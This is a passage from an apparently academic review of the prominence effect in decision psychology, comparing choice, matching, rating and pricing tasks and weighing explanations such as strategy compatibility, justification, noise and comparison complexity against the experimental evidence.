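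Scale compatibility cannot explain the prominence effect by itself, because it changes an attribute's weight according to the unit of the answer, regardless of the attribute's importance. In *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, Fischer and Hawkins found that in decisions without risk, the difference between qualitative and quantitative tasks was much larger than simple scale-compatibility effects.

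### The form of the answer or its purpose

Fischer and Hawkins favoured *strategy compatibility*, their name for an idea already present in the 1988 account. It is the hypothesis that people tend to reason qualitatively in qualitative tasks such as choice, and quantitatively in quantitative tasks such as matching. Qualitative reasoning, such as "take the one with the better technical score", uses only the order of the options on each attribute, while quantitative reasoning needs a rate of exchange between the attributes.

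The strategy compatibility hypothesis also makes predictions that the original comparison could not test. It implies that the primary attribute should lose weight whenever people reason with quantities, including when they state what an option is worth in money, and Fischer and Hawkins found this. For options that differ in price and quality, scale compatibility predicts the same result, because the answer is in the same unit as the price. Strategy compatibility is the better explanation of the two because the general effect of reasoning with quantities is stronger than the effect of a shared unit.

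Two of their other results are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Judgments of strength of preference resembled choices, and ratings fell between choice and matching, although both judgments and ratings express degree. The hypothesis could still hold if people first decide which option they prefer and only then how strongly, or if giving a mark out of ten takes less calculation than filling in a missing score. Both explanations are plausible, but they make it hard to say in advance which tasks count as quantitative.

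*Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* (Fischer, Carmon, Ariely and Zauberman, 1999) explains the difference by the goal of the task rather than the form of the answer. According to its *task-goal hypothesis*, people give the primary attribute more weight when they are trying to tell options apart than when they are trying to make them equal. A person who has to put one engineer above another can use the more important attribute as the reason. Making the two equal requires offsetting a lead on one attribute with a lead on the other, so the person also has to consider the secondary attribute.

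Ordinary choice and matching differ in both the form of the answer and the goal. *Choice-based matching*, a method decision analysts use to measure trade-offs, combines the answer form of choice with the goal of matching. An interviewer asks whether the respondent would hire X or a version of Y with a technical score of 70, rather than asking for Y's missing score. If the respondent picks X, the interviewer tries 82, then perhaps 76, and continues until the respondent can't decide. Every answer is a choice, so strategy compatibility implies that technical knowledge should weigh as much as in any other choice. But the purpose of the series is to find an equality, so the task-goal hypothesis implies a lower weight, provided that respondents understand that purpose.

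The three studies in the 1999 article extended the prominence effect to choice-based matching and to *difference comparison*, another method from decision analysis. The article concluded that the results strongly supported the task-goal hypothesis and cast doubt on the competing explanations. If that conclusion is right, an analyst cannot restore the weights of ordinary choice just by replacing the blanks with a series of yes-or-no questions.

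Other experiments suggest that choices aimed at making two options equal differ from ordinary choices. Slovic and colleagues describe work by Delquié and de Neufville, who used converging choices to find the value of one attribute that made two options equal. They then removed a value of the other attribute and had the same people restore the equality. People didn't return to the original figure, as they would have if they were consistent, and their errors showed that they gave more weight to whichever attribute they were adjusting. Scale compatibility therefore affects a series of choices even when nobody has to state a number.

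The smokers in Slovic's early experiment provide weaker evidence that the form of the answer is not all that matters. They drew their indifference curves by accepting or refusing combinations, so if only the form mattered, the curves should have given money the same weight as their later choices did. The choices favoured money more than the curves did, but tie-breaking could also explain this, and nine people are too few to settle the question.

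### Changing the values instead of the weights

The explanations so far assume that people see the options the same way in every task and differ only in how they combine what they see. The Swedish psychologist Henry Montgomery proposed that people who choose also *restructure* the options, revising their opinion of the values until one option seems to dominate or nearly dominate. An employer who leans towards X might come to see Y's 78 for technical knowledge as worryingly low and X's 76 for human relations as good enough. X's lead on the primary attribute then seems larger and Y's lead on the secondary attribute smaller.

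We can't tell from choices alone whether people give technical knowledge more weight or perceive the differences in it as larger, because doubling every difference has exactly the same effect in the linear model as doubling the weight. To distinguish the two, a researcher has to ask people separately what they think of each value.

In *Preference Judgments and Choice*, Montgomery, Gärling and colleagues (1990) tested 80 students on eight problems, including the engineer problem and a version of the traffic accident problem. A pilot group had first matched the options in each pair. One group of students then chose between the two options. A second group rated both options from 0 to 100 on the same page, and a third rated each option on a separate page, with seven other pages in between. Before answering, all three groups rated every value, such as 86 for technical knowledge, from −6 to +6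 according to how far it hindered or helped their goals.

The table omits a problem about restaurants for a hungry person. The researchers had assumed that portion size would be the primary attribute, but very few students in any group preferred larger portions to tastier food. The preference score is the average share of pairs in which a student favoured the option that was better on the primary attribute, with ties counted as half. The other columns show how far apart students rated the two values of each attribute.

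| Task | Preference score | Difference on the primary attribute | Difference on the secondary attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | 0.70 | 4.58 | 2.81 |
| Judging both options together | 0.60 | 4.43 | 3.36 |
| Judging each option separately | 0.53 | 1.09 | 2.08 |

Once the researchers controlled for the ratings of the values, the task itself had no significant effect on the preference scores. They concluded that choosing affects preferences by changing how people evaluate the information. But the change in evaluation may not have come first. Students in the choice group read about the choice before they rated the values, so some may have settled on an option and then rated its values to match.

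Seeing the options side by side also seems to account for much of the change. The difference on the primary attribute rose from 1.09 to 4.43 when students judged both options together, and hardly rose further when they had to choose. Choosing differed from judging the options together mainly in producing a smaller difference on the secondary attribute. The gap between these two groups' preference scores, 0.70 against 0.60, fell just short of statistical significance.

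Students who saw both options together might have silently chosen one and then rated it higher. To discourage this, Montgomery, Selart and colleagues (1994), in *The Judgment-Choice Discrepancy*, added two similar options to each problem. One problem, for example, had four candidates for a teaching post.

| Candidate | Subject knowledge | Teaching skill (primary) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 93 | 69 |
| B | 77 | 85 |
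| C | 91 | 74 |
| D | 75 | 90 |

The researchers had used a pilot group's answers to make C and D about equally good. They then made A and B from C and D by lowering teaching skill by five points and raising subject knowledge by two. Half of the 72 students chose one option in each problem, and the other half rated every option from 0 to 100. The researchers expected a gap between choice and judgment when the extra options were present, like the one they had found with separate pages in 1990.

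The prominence effect was about as large when students judged the options as when they chose one. Students favored the option that was better on the primary attribute between 61% and 71% of the time in the three groups that chose, and between 58% and 71% in the three that gave marks. No group favored the matched alternative more than 29% of the time. With twelve students in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference between choosing and judging, but the effect in the judgments is too large to dismiss.

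A third of the students thought aloud. Those who were choosing talked more about the option they chose than about its rival, averaging 3.1 statements per problem against 2.4. Those who gave marks talked less about the option they preferred, averaging 4.2 statements against 5.4 for the other. The researchers took these reports as evidence that people restructure more when they choose. But another third of the students rated the individual values, and their ratings showed no such difference. Since the prominence effect was just as strong in the judgments, restructuring could not fully explain it.

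### Why ratings behave like choices

Selart and his colleagues looked for one principle that would cover both choice and rating. Their *structure compatibility* hypothesis is that the primary attribute gains weight when the answer is simpler than the information, because people can then simplify the problem. In matching, a person sees a set of differences and has to give a difference that makes up for another, so the answer has the same structure as the information. A choice or a rating is simpler because it reduces those differences to a single verdict.

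In their other experiment with medical treatments, Selart and colleagues measured the weights in both tasks. Students matched pairs of treatments that differed in effectiveness and pain relief, and rated treatments one at a time by how much they would want to receive them. Among the 16 students who considered only those two attributes, a point of effectiveness was worth an average of 1.85 points of pain relief in matching. In the ratings it was worth 4.25 points, even after the researchers left out four students who gave pain relief zero or negative weight.

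The other 16 students read, in the rating task, that every treatment worked in only 25% of cases. The researchers expected probability to become the primary attribute and reduce the weight given to effectiveness. The ratio in these students' ratings was 2.32, lower than in the first group's ratings, and their ratio in matching was 1.52. But the two groups' shifts between matching and rating did not differ statistically significantly. Probability was also the same for every treatment, so it gave the students no reason to prefer one to another, and the result is weak evidence about what happens when probabilities differ.

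In the matching task, the weights depended on which figure was missing. For the less effective treatment, the average ratio was 3.47 when students filled in its effectiveness and 1.86 when they filled in its pain relief. For the more effective treatment, the ratios were 1.49 and 1.35. Each attribute weighed more when students had to fill it in, as scale compatibility predicts. But all four ratios were below the 4.25 from the first group's ratings, so which figure was missing doesn't seem to explain the whole difference.

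These results conflict with those of Lemli and Landy, where effectiveness gained weight in matching. Their participants judged what was ethical to fund, whereas Selart's students imagined being the patient, and a different attribute may matter most when people spend public money. In both studies, however, matching and rating gave different results, as structure compatibility predicts.

Selart's dissertation, *Preference Reversals in Judgment and Choice* (1994), combines four papers on the question, including both of the earlier studies with Montgomery. Most of the experiments had found a prominence effect in ratings as well as in choices, which he considered evidence against strategy compatibility. He thought structure compatibility was the more promising explanation overall and that restructuring explained choices better than ratings, but he did not think either could account for all the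 results.

### Where the explanations still disagree

The strategy compatibility, task goals and structure compatibility explanations all predict that the primary attribute will weigh more in plain choice than in plain matching, but their predictions differ more for three other tasks.

| Task | Strategy compatibility | Task goals | Structure compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating options one at a time | Less weight than in choice | Unclear | About as much as in choice |
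| Pricing options one at a time | Less weight than in choice | Less weight than in choice | Unclear |
| Choices that close in on indifference | About as much as in other choices | Less weight than in other choices | About as much as in other choices |

Results from rating tasks are evidence against the simple view that any numerical answer makes people weigh the attributes more evenly. They do not refute every version of strategy compatibility. In Fischer and Hawkins's work, the results for ratings fell between those for choice and matching, as we might expect if rating an option takes some quantitative reasoning but less than filling in a missing value.

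The results for ratings also conflict. Montgomery's students showed almost no preference for the primary attribute when they judged options on separate pages, while Selart's showed a strong one when they rated treatments singly, possibly because they rated 25 treatments on the same two scales and could easily compare each with the one before. The delayed payments were also a series of similar options, and their ratings agreed with the choices. In Montgomery's experiment, the previous page might have concerned a summer job or a road-safety programme. People who rate a long series of similar options may be trying to tell them apart, in which case the task-goal hypothesis would explain these results, but none of these experiments tested this by varying the series.

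Structure compatibility does not easily explain pricing. A price is a single figure, so it looks as simple as a rating, yet Fischer and Hawkins found that monetary valuations resembled matching. Selart could answer that pricing is a kind of matching because it balances an option against money. That answer is close to the task-goal hypothesis, because it distinguishes pricing from rating by the fact that pricing makes two things equal.

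Mellers and colleagues proposed that people combine information differently in each task, which could make ratings and prices differ without any change of weight. For some of their gambles, people seemed to add the value of the probability to the value of the prize when they rated attractiveness, but to multiply the two when they named a price. A good chance of winning would then raise a gamble's rating whatever the prize, but would add little to its price when the prize was small, which could explain why ratings favour safer bets. This explanation is harder to apply to the engineers, because multiplying is natural for a prize and the chance of winning it but not for two separate merits of a candidate.

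Choices that close in on indifference favour the task-goal hypothesis, and they are the clearest evidence for any of the three hypotheses over the others. The hypothesis still leaves open what people do differently when they try to tell options apart. They might ignore the secondary attribute, give it less weight, or persuade themselves that its differences are small. Each of these would produce the same choices between the engineers. The think-aloud reports and the ratings of individual values should distinguish them, but the two did not agree.

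## Is the need to justify a choice the cause?

An employer who hires X can defend the decision simply by saying that technical knowledge matters more for this post and X has more of it. An employer who hires Y has to argue that 15 points of human relations make up for 8 points of technical knowledge, and anyone can dispute that trade-off. According to the *justification hypothesis*, this difference causes the prominence effect, because people choose by the attribute that gives them the best defence, and they need to defend a choice more than a valuation.

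The need to justify a choice can explain the prominence effect only if people feel less need to justify a matching answer, or if the best justification differs between the two tasks. Otherwise, they would have no reason to weigh the attributes differently. The best justification could differ. In the traffic-accident problem, a respondent who fills in $40 million in the matching task can say that both programmes then cost the same per life saved, and that answer is about as easy to defend as choosing the programme that saves more lives.

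### From a conjecture to a general theory

Slovic concluded from his first experiments that people choose by methods that are easy to explain and justify to themselves and to others. He noted that these methods also spare people numerical calculation. In his experiments the two advantages always went together, so a student who took the gift package with more cash may have wanted a good reason or just an easy decision. He did not compare people who had to defend their choices with people who didn't.

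In 1988, Tversky and colleagues proposed that people choose in three steps and rely on the more important attribute only if the first two don't settle the choice. This account also fits both motives, saving effort and being able to justify the choice, because each step takes little calculation and supplies an argument, though the arguments get weaker from one step to the next.

In *Reason-based choice*, Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993) turned the idea into a general approach to decisions. They proposed that people who need to choose often seek and construct reasons to resolve the conflict between the options and to justify the choice to themselves and others. If people construct reasons, an employer might have no view on how much technical knowledge matters until the choice requires one.

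Montgomery and colleagues suggested that choosing involves more commitment and conflict than judging, which may put people under more pressure to find consistent support for one option. They thought the students in their experiment had come to see the arguments as clearly favouring one option. But they didn't vary commitment, and the students were only answering a questionnaire, which didn't commit them to hiring an engineer or funding a road-safety programme.

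### To oneself, to an audience, or afterwards

"Justify" covers several processes. People may need a reason in order to feel that they are deciding well. They may expect others to criticize the choice, so they pick the option they can best defend. Or they may choose on other grounds, such as habit or saving effort, and think of a reason only when someone asks. In that last case, the justification doesn't affect the choice.

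These possibilities lead to different predictions. Suppose some of the people choosing an engineer learn that they will have to explain their decision to a manager who cares most about human relations.

| When the justification matters | Expecting to explain the choice | A manager who cares most about human relations |
|---|---|---|
| Before the choice, to oneself | Little change | Little change |
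| Before the choice, to an audience | Larger prominence effect if the audience values the primary attribute | More people choose Y |
| Only after the choice | No change | Same choices, but different stated reasons |

Varying the set of options might separate a reason that people need for themselves from one they think of later, which varying the audience can't do. *A Model of Justification* (Ridout, 2020) describes a person who has a true preference but feels compelled to choose an option that comes first under some ranking they consider justifiable. If several options qualify, the person takes the one they truly prefer.

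Suppose an employer privately prefers Y to X, and thinks it justifiable to rank candidates by technical knowledge alone or by human relations alone. X ranks first on technical knowledge and Y on human relations, so the employer can defend either and hires Y. Then a third candidate, Z, applies, with scores of 70 for technical knowledge and 95 for human relations. The employer likes Z least, but Z outranks Y on human relations. The employer can now defend hiring only X or Z, and so hires X. Someone who chose by preference and found the reasons afterwards would have hired Y both times.

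Ridout developed the model to study subjects such as charitable giving, discrimination and bribery, where people may have motives they would rather not act on openly. To apply it to the prominence effect, we have to assume that matching reveals the true preference and that choice has the extra constraint of being justifiable. The model would then be quite useful, because Ridout proves that if we know a person's true preference, we can use their choices to infer which justifications they accept. But in the experiments on scale compatibility, matching answers depended on which value was missing, so it is doubtful that they reveal true preferences.

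### Does expecting an audience change the choice?

Itamar Simonson's *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989) used the *attraction effect* to test the influence of an audience. In this effect, an option tends to become more popular when a new option is added that is worse than it in every respect, but not worse than its rival in every respect. In the engineer problem, adding a candidate with 84 for technical knowledge and 70 for human relations would favor X, because X is better than the new candidate on both attributes, while Y is better only on human relations.

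The attraction effect was stronger among people who expected others to evaluate them. People also thought the favoured option was easier to justify, and less likely to draw criticism, when the inferior option was present. This second result is useful because it measures justifiability separately from the choice. Together, the two results are good evidence that people choose partly with a defence in mind. The comparison with the inferior option seems to work as an argument by itself. The defence doesn't have to be a ranking of the kind Ridout describes, since no sensible ranking would put the inferior option first.

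However, the attraction effect can favour either attribute. Adding a third candidate who scores 75 for technical knowledge and 88 for human relations would make Y easier to defend, because Y is better on both. So the experiments support the idea that an audience makes people look for a defence, but not that they will base it on the primary attribute. The experiments also compared choices with other choices, not with matching answers.

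A direct test would need four groups. Two would choose between the engineers and two would do the matching task, filling in a missing score. One group in each pair would expect to explain its answers to others. If that expectation causes the prominence effect, the share favouring X should rise above 65% among the accountable choosers and stay near 34% in matching. If the share rose equally in both tasks, accountability would increase the weight of the primary attribute but would not explain the difference between choice and matching. Slovic, Tversky and Montgomery all compared tasks without varying accountability in this way, so their experiments don't answer the question.

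*Good Reasons Sell*, a study of group and individual investors, cites Irwin and Davis (1995), who examined choice and matching in groups. Group members have each other as an audience, but they also have to reach a consensus, so groups differ from individuals in more than accountability.

The British pandemic experiment asked some participants to imagine working for the treasury or the health authorities. Those in the treasury role were less likely than the control group to choose the programme that saved more lives, as we would expect if they had a cost-conscious audience in mind. But so were those in the health role, where saving lives should be easiest to defend. A role can also change what people think their job is, so the experiment is a weak test of accountability.

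Other results suggest that an audience is not the main cause. The prominence effect appears in ordinary questionnaires, where nobody asks for an explanation, although respondents might still imagine what the researcher will think of them. It also appears in two tasks that, unlike choice, don't commit people to anything. In *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, the primary attribute had more influence when people judged how strongly they preferred one option than when they did matching, and Selart found the effect in ratings too.

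A defender of the hypothesis could reply that people want a reason whenever they judge which option is better. That is plausible, but the defender would then have to drop the idea that choice is special because it has consequences. The hypothesis would also be hard to distinguish from strategy compatibility, the view that people tend to reason qualitatively in such tasks whether or not they want to justify their answer.

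### When people can't declare a tie

Erlandsson (2021), in *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested in separate evaluation*, treats justifiability and prominence as separate properties. An attribute is justifiable if people think it should influence the decision. It is prominent if it has more influence on choices than on other ways of comparing the same options. He also considers *evaluability*, how easily people can judge a value without anything to compare it with. The number of patients a project can treat is highly justifiable, since most people agree that helping more is better. But it has low evaluability, because it is hard to say whether six patients is a lot.

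Across ten studies, 9,187 people read about medical projects in one of three modes:

- In *separate evaluation*, each person saw one project, rated it from 0 to 100 and decided what share of a budget it should get.
- In *joint evaluation*, each person saw two projects side by side, rated both and divided money between them. The instructions said to divide it equally if the projects were equally worthy.
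- In *forced choice*, each person saw the same two projects and had to pick one. Erlandsson suggested that anyone who found them equally attractive use a random number generator.

In some pairs, both projects treated the same number of patients, usually six. In others, the project with the feature of interest treated two fewer, usually four against six. For relatives and for identified patients, whom the text described as individuals, the numbers were three against three and one against three. The table shows how many people favoured the project with the feature, with equal ratings split evenly between the two projects.

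| Feature of the project | Equal numbers: ratings | Equal numbers: choice | Two fewer patients: ratings | Two fewer patients: choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women rather than men | 52.0% | 77.5% | 18.2% | 30.7% |
| Children rather than adults | 61.6% | 88.7% | 38.1% | 60.3% |
| Americans rather than Poles | 49.2% | 85.1% | 28.0% | 46.9% |
| Relatives rather than strangers | 66.4% | 85.7% | 37.5% | 70.3% |
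| People with healthy habits rather than smokers | 59.4% | 81.3% | 38.9% | 58.9% |
| Treatment now rather than in a year | 94.4% | 98.5% | 62.7% | 79.7% |
| Identified children rather than unidentified ones | 60.2% | 72.6% | 11.5% | 13.2% |
| Everyone in need rather than 6 in 100 | 73.4% | 83.8% | 60.7% | 46.5% |

The preference for women is the hardest to explain by a need to justify the choice to others. In joint evaluation, 63 of 75 people divided the money exactly equally between six women and six men, and the average ratings were almost the same. But 62 of the 80 people who had to choose picked the women, including 68% of the men. If people had a good public defence for favouring women, they could have used it in joint evaluation, where they saw the same two projects. Most of them treated the patients equally, which is presumably the position they would defend.

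The choosers could have defended equality too, by using the random number generator. Erlandsson didn't record how many did, but the generator would have led about half of its users to pick the men. Only 22.5% of the choosers picked the men, so probably no more than about 45% used it.

Erlandsson suggests that equality is the most justifiable preference, and that people who can't express it fall back on the second most justifiable one, which is to value women more highly. This keeps justification as the cause. But the only evidence that favouring women is easier to defend than favouring men, or than leaving it to chance, is that people chose it. Without a separate measure of justifiability, like the one in Simonson's experiments, we could explain the opposite result the same way.

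Ties may account for most of this shift. In the ratings, 22 people favoured the women, 19 favoured the men and 34 gave equal scores. If everyone who gave equal scores had chosen the women, 56 of the 75 choices would have gone to the women, or about 75%, close to the 77.5% that Erlandsson found. Ties also arose in his earlier matching study, where people who had valued men and women equally then mostly chose to help the women. When the other project could treat two more men, most people chose the men.

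Pairs with unequal numbers of patients are a better test. The number of patients is the clearest example of a justifiable attribute, so if choosing makes people look for the option that is easiest to defend, forced choice should move them towards the project that treats more patients. People clearly moved that way only in the comparison with a project that could treat everyone in need. In several other comparisons they moved away from the larger number.

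The shift was largest for relatives. Only 24 of 72 people rated the project for one relative above the project for three strangers, but 70.3% of those who had to choose picked it. Ties can't explain this, since only six people gave equal ratings, and adding all six to the 24 would have raised the share to only about 42%. A difference in the questions might explain some of it. People rated how good each project was and how worthy of financing, and a person can think that three strangers are the worthier cause and still choose to save a relative.

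The other shifts away from the larger number were smaller. For children and for people with healthy habits, the choices differed significantly from the ratings but not from how people divided the money. Erlandsson also notes that moving from joint evaluation to forced choice both rules out a tie and changes the task. Researchers could separate these two differences by forbidding equal ratings or by letting choosers decline to choose.

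Erlandsson's results still give some reason to treat justifiability and prominence as separate properties. Nationality weighed little against the number of patients in the ratings, which he takes as a sign of low justifiability, but it gained a lot of influence in forced choice. The proportion of patients a project could save weighed heavily in the ratings but lost influence in forced choice. However, he inferred both properties from people's preferences and didn't ask them what they thought they could defend.

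### What people say after they have chosen

Researchers in Sweden asked about reasons more directly in two experiments on charitable giving. In the first, 197 students had to divide 5 kronor unequally between two charity projects and rank eight possible reasons for their decision. In the second, 444 people each saw one of three versions of a choice between saving otters and saving hedgehogs. They made the choice, rated 13 reasons and marked the most important.

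| Project | People who chose it | Type of reason | Marked as most important by those who chose it | Marked as most important by those who chose the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes an animal with a name and picture | 82 of 147 | Emotion | 53.4% | 15.5% |
| Saves all 30 animals at risk, rather than 32 of 800 | 89 of 147 | Effectiveness | 74.7% | 60.7% |
| Saves Swedish animals rather than Polish ones | 109 of 148 | Responsibility | 47.8% | 3.3% |

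People give different reasons for different choices, and those reasons aren't always about numbers. Many of those who chose the Swedish animals cited a responsibility to help, and people may defend helping a relative instead of three strangers in the same way. If so, the shift towards relatives in forced choice might still come from a need to justify the choice, with duty as the justification instead of the number of patients.

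But people gave their reasons after choosing, so the reasons can't show what caused the choice. In the second row of the table, for example, most of the people who chose to save 30 animals gave effectiveness as their main reason, although the other project would have saved 32. They may have sincerely believed that saving every animal at risk did more good, or they may have chosen for another reason and then picked a respectable explanation from the list. The difference between the two groups in that row was also not statistically significant.

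The people who chose the Polish animals gave more weight to several other reasons, including effectiveness, even though both projects would save 30 animals. The researchers thought these people felt they were going against a moral principle and used whatever justification was available. If so, the justification came after the choice, and it would matter most to people who had chosen the less defensible option.

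The list contained no social reasons, such as fear of criticism, so we can't tell from the experiments whether an imagined audience influenced anyone. The experiments also had no matching task. They do help with the problem of ties, because the students in the first experiment had to favour one project. Only 82 of 179 gave more to the project with an identified child, so forcing people to favour one project does not always produce a majority for the more emotional appeal.

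### Are "most important" and "easiest to justify" the same?

The engineer problem can't show whether respondents favour technical knowledge because it is important or because it is easy to defend. They read that it matters more for the post, which both makes it important and gives them a defence for choosing by it. Public services often have a similar shared standard. *Prominence effect in healthcare priority setting* describes the prominent value as "the most important, defensible" one, which is reasonable when the choice is between health and cost, because health fits both descriptions.

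When there is no such standard, an attribute's importance can differ from how well it justifies a choice. An inferior third candidate can make Y easier to defend without making human relations more important. An important attribute can also provide a poor defence. Evangelidis found in *Preference Construction under Prominence* that people chose the option that was worse on the more important attribute more often when that attribute's values seemed less reliable. An employer would find it hard to defend hiring X because of a badly designed technical test. But an employer who only wanted the better engineer would also trust that test less, so the result doesn't prove that people were looking for a justification.

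Importance is the safer guide for predicting a choice, because researchers have usually measured or specified it. The students who rated the attributes for Slovic, for example, reported what mattered to them, not what they could defend. It remains a plausible hypothesis that the important attribute gains weight because it is easier to justify. Researchers could test this by asking one group which attribute is more important and another which option they would rather defend to a critic, then seeing which answers better predict the gap between choice and matching. A better predictor than importance could exist, since importance correlated only moderately with choice across Slovic's ten pairs.

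## Could noise or hard questions produce the gap?

The explanations so far assume that people weigh the attributes differently when choosing than when matching. A sceptic could reply that each person has one stable exchange rate between, say, lives and money, but makes mistakes in both tasks. If those mistakes differ between the tasks, their answers can differ too, even with unchanged preferences.

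### One exchange rate, two sets of errors

Suppose everyone who sees the two road-safety programmes values a life at $0.5 million. The cheaper programme costs $12 million and the safer one saves 70 more lives, so the two would be equally good if the safer one cost 12 + 70 × 0.5 = $47 million. It costs $55 million, so everyone prefers the cheaper programme.

Suppose people have only a rough sense of this figure, so each time they answer, they act on $47 million plus a random error that is as likely to be positive as negative. In matching, they take time to work out a number, so the errors are small, with a standard deviation of $5 million. In choice, they go by a quick impression, and the standard deviation is $30 million. If the errors are normally distributed, about 5% of people will write a figure above $55 million in matching, but about 39% will choose the safer programme. A researcher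 would find a gap of 34 percentage points and might conclude that lives count for more in choice, although everyone has the same exchange rate in both tasks.

However large the errors in choice become, the share choosing the safer programme stays below 50% in this example, because more than half of the impressions still fall below $55 million. To get a larger share, some people must really prefer the safer programme. Call their share *s*. At most, all of them choose it, along with half of the others by mistake:

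*share in choice* ≤ *s* + (1 − *s*)/2

In matching, at least half of those who really prefer the safer programme will give an answer that favours it:

*share in matching* ≥ *s*/2

Subtracting one from the other shows that the gap can't exceed 50 points, whatever *s* is. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* proves this limit for any two options, provided each person's errors are symmetrical. In the real traffic-accident problem, 4% of matching answers favoured the safer programme, so at most 8% of people could really have preferred it. At most 54% should then have chosen it, but 68% did. If the groups were as large as those in the pollution problem, the 14-point excess is nearly three times its standard error.

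The proofs also give narrower limits under further assumptions. One holds if people's errors are also unrelated to their preferences. The narrowest holds if, in addition, preferences are spread symmetrically around the average. With that limit, the same option must have the majority in both tasks. The table applies these limits to results from earlier sections.

| Problem | Choice | Matching | Possible with symmetrical errors? | And errors unrelated to preferences? | And symmetrical preferences? |
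|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents | 68% | 4% | No | No | No |
| Engineers | 65% | 34% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pollution | 48% | 12% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| British pandemic problem, control group | 47% | At most 5% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Random error alone could therefore produce the British result, even though the gap was over 40 points. On average, the matching answers in the 1988 problems were also more one-sided than the choices, as we would expect if people choose more erratically than they match.

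### Choices and valuations of bets

The researchers who derived these limits applied them to bets. They collected 323 earlier experiments that compared choices with valuations, and 424 more from two recent projects in which the same people did both. More people favoured the safer option in choice than in valuation in 72% of the earlier experiments and 80% of the recent ones. A conventional test rejected the hypothesis that the shares favouring the safer option were equal in 67% and 55% of the experiments, respectively. But under the strictest assumptions in the table, the researchers could reject stable preferences in only 20% and 12%. When they assumed only symmetrical errors, these figures fell to 3% and zero.

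Shares are a weak test, however, because people's errors can produce so many combinations of them. The recent projects asked about each bet at several values, so the researchers could also estimate the average preference in each task. In 77% or 82% of the 84 sets of comparisons, depending on the method, they rejected the hypothesis that these averages were equal. The sets had an average of 815 people each.

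People were more cautious in choice in about half of the sets and more cautious in valuation in the rest. When they compared a sure amount with a bet that had two possible outcomes, choices tended to be more cautious, as in the classic reversals. With three possible outcomes, valuations tended to be more cautious. Comparisons between two bets showed no consistent direction. These estimates assume that preferences and errors are normally distributed, although the valuations were somewhat skewed.

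Choices also varied about twice as much as valuations. If preferences are stable, the extra variation is error, and valuations are the more precise measure. The researchers didn't conclude that valuations are less biased. They recommended using both tasks, since the framing of a question may distort either one.

The limits on the gap apply to engineers and road-safety programmes as much as to bets, but these estimates apply only to bets. We can't use them to determine whether people are more erratic when choosing between engineers than when matching them, or whether a clear primary attribute pushes the differences in one direction.

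### What makes a comparison hard

Errors may also depend on the question. According to Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, two options are hard to compare when each has large advantages that nearly cancel out. For options with several attributes, their measure of how easy a comparison is rises with the ratio

*difference in total value* / *sum of the differences in value on each attribute*

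Suppose an employer thinks a technical point is worth 2.5 human relations points. X's technical lead is then worth 20 human relations points and Y's lead on human relations is 15, so the ratio is (20 − 15)/(20 + 15), or about 0.14. If the leads were worth 6 and 1, X would still be 5 points better overall, but the ratio would be 5/7, or about 0.71, and the comparison would be much easier. If X led on both attributes, the ratio would be 1, its maximum, because the employer wouldn't face a trade-off.

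In the model, people have stable preferences but get only a noisy impression of which option is better, and the impression is noisier when the ratio is low. In a choice between two options, this causes random mistakes, but people still pick the better option more often than not. In valuations, the mistakes tend to go in one direction. Researchers often obtain a valuation with a *price list*, in which people choose between an option and each of a series of sure amounts. Someone who can't tell where a bet belongs on the list will tend to put it near the middle.

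Shubatt and Yang's experiments used a 94% chance of $4.75 and a 19% chance of $23.50, both worth about $4.47 on average. Suppose a cautious person would really pay $4.30 for the safer bet and $4.00 for the long shot, and each list runs from zero to the bet's prize. The safer bet is almost a sure amount, so it is easy to compare with money, and its price moves only a little towards the middle of its list. The percentages here are invented.

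| Bet | True worth | Middle of the list | Move towards the middle | Stated price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% chance of $4.75 | $4.30 | $2.38 | 10% | $4.11 |
| 19% chance of $23.50 | $4.00 | $11.75 | 20% | $5.55 |

A typical person usually chooses the safer bet but puts a higher price on the long shot. Random error of equal size in both directions could not produce this result, because the typical person's price would still be correct.

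### Making the reversals disappear

If reversals occur because long shots are hard to compare with money, valuing the bets in a different unit should remove them. Shubatt and Yang asked some people what chance of winning $24 would be as good as each bet. A long shot, such as a 19% chance of $23.50, is easy to compare with a chance of $24. The safer bet is now hard to compare, so its valuation should rise towards the middle of the range.

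In the experiment, 151 people judged bets and 152 judged delayed payments, such as $8.25 in 30 days and $27 in 750 days. Everyone made 16 choices and gave 12 valuations, some in money and others in the new unit. For the delayed payments, the new unit was how many days' wait would make $27.50 as good as the payment on offer. The figures below are differences between median valuations across nine pairs of options.

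| Options | Favoured in choice | Valued in money | Valued in the new unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets | Safer bet | Long shot higher by $0.88 to $1.50 | Safer bet higher by 27 to 32 percentage points |
| Delayed payments | Earlier payment | Later payment higher in seven of nine pairs | Earlier payment better by 443 to 574 days |

The reversal in the group as a whole disappeared when people stated their valuations in chances or days instead of money. In the groups that used money, people who were less sure of their valuations reversed more often. The reversal rate among those with above-median uncertainty was 15.6 percentage points higher for bets, just short of statistical significance, and 16.2 points higher for delayed payments.

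However, scale compatibility predicts the same result, since answering in chances should favour the bet with the better chance, and answering in days should favour the shorter wait. So the experiment shows that the unit matters, but not that it matters because of how hard the comparison is.

Another of their experiments separates the two explanations better. Some of its 302 participants put a money value on chances of winning from 3% to 97%. They overvalued small chances and undervalued large ones, as a pull towards the middle would imply. Others stated what chance of winning would be as good as a sure amount, and the pattern reversed. Under the simple weighting formula used earlier for bets, extra weight on the prize would raise the value of every uncertain bet, including those with a large chance of winning. So scale compatibility in that form can't explain this result, though it may still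 add to the effect.

Shubatt and Yang also tested their measure on options with two to four attributes. People chose phone plans for an imaginary customer whose data use they knew, so each problem had a correct answer. When they saw the same problem twice, they changed their answer about 5% of the time if one plan was better in nearly every respect, but more than four times as often in the hardest comparisons. This supports the view that trade-offs make choices noisier, which should also be true for the engineers. But nobody filled in a missing fee, so the experiment doesn't show that hard comparisons distort matching. The model also explained only 70% of the predictable variation in these choices, compared with over 90% for bets and delayed payments.

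### Hiding the other option

People might also misprice a bet because, according to *salience theory*, they give too much weight to outcomes that stand out. A person who prices a long shot on its own compares the prize with getting nothing, so the prize stands out more than it would beside another bet. If this causes reversals, they should become rarer when people can see the other bet while they name a price.

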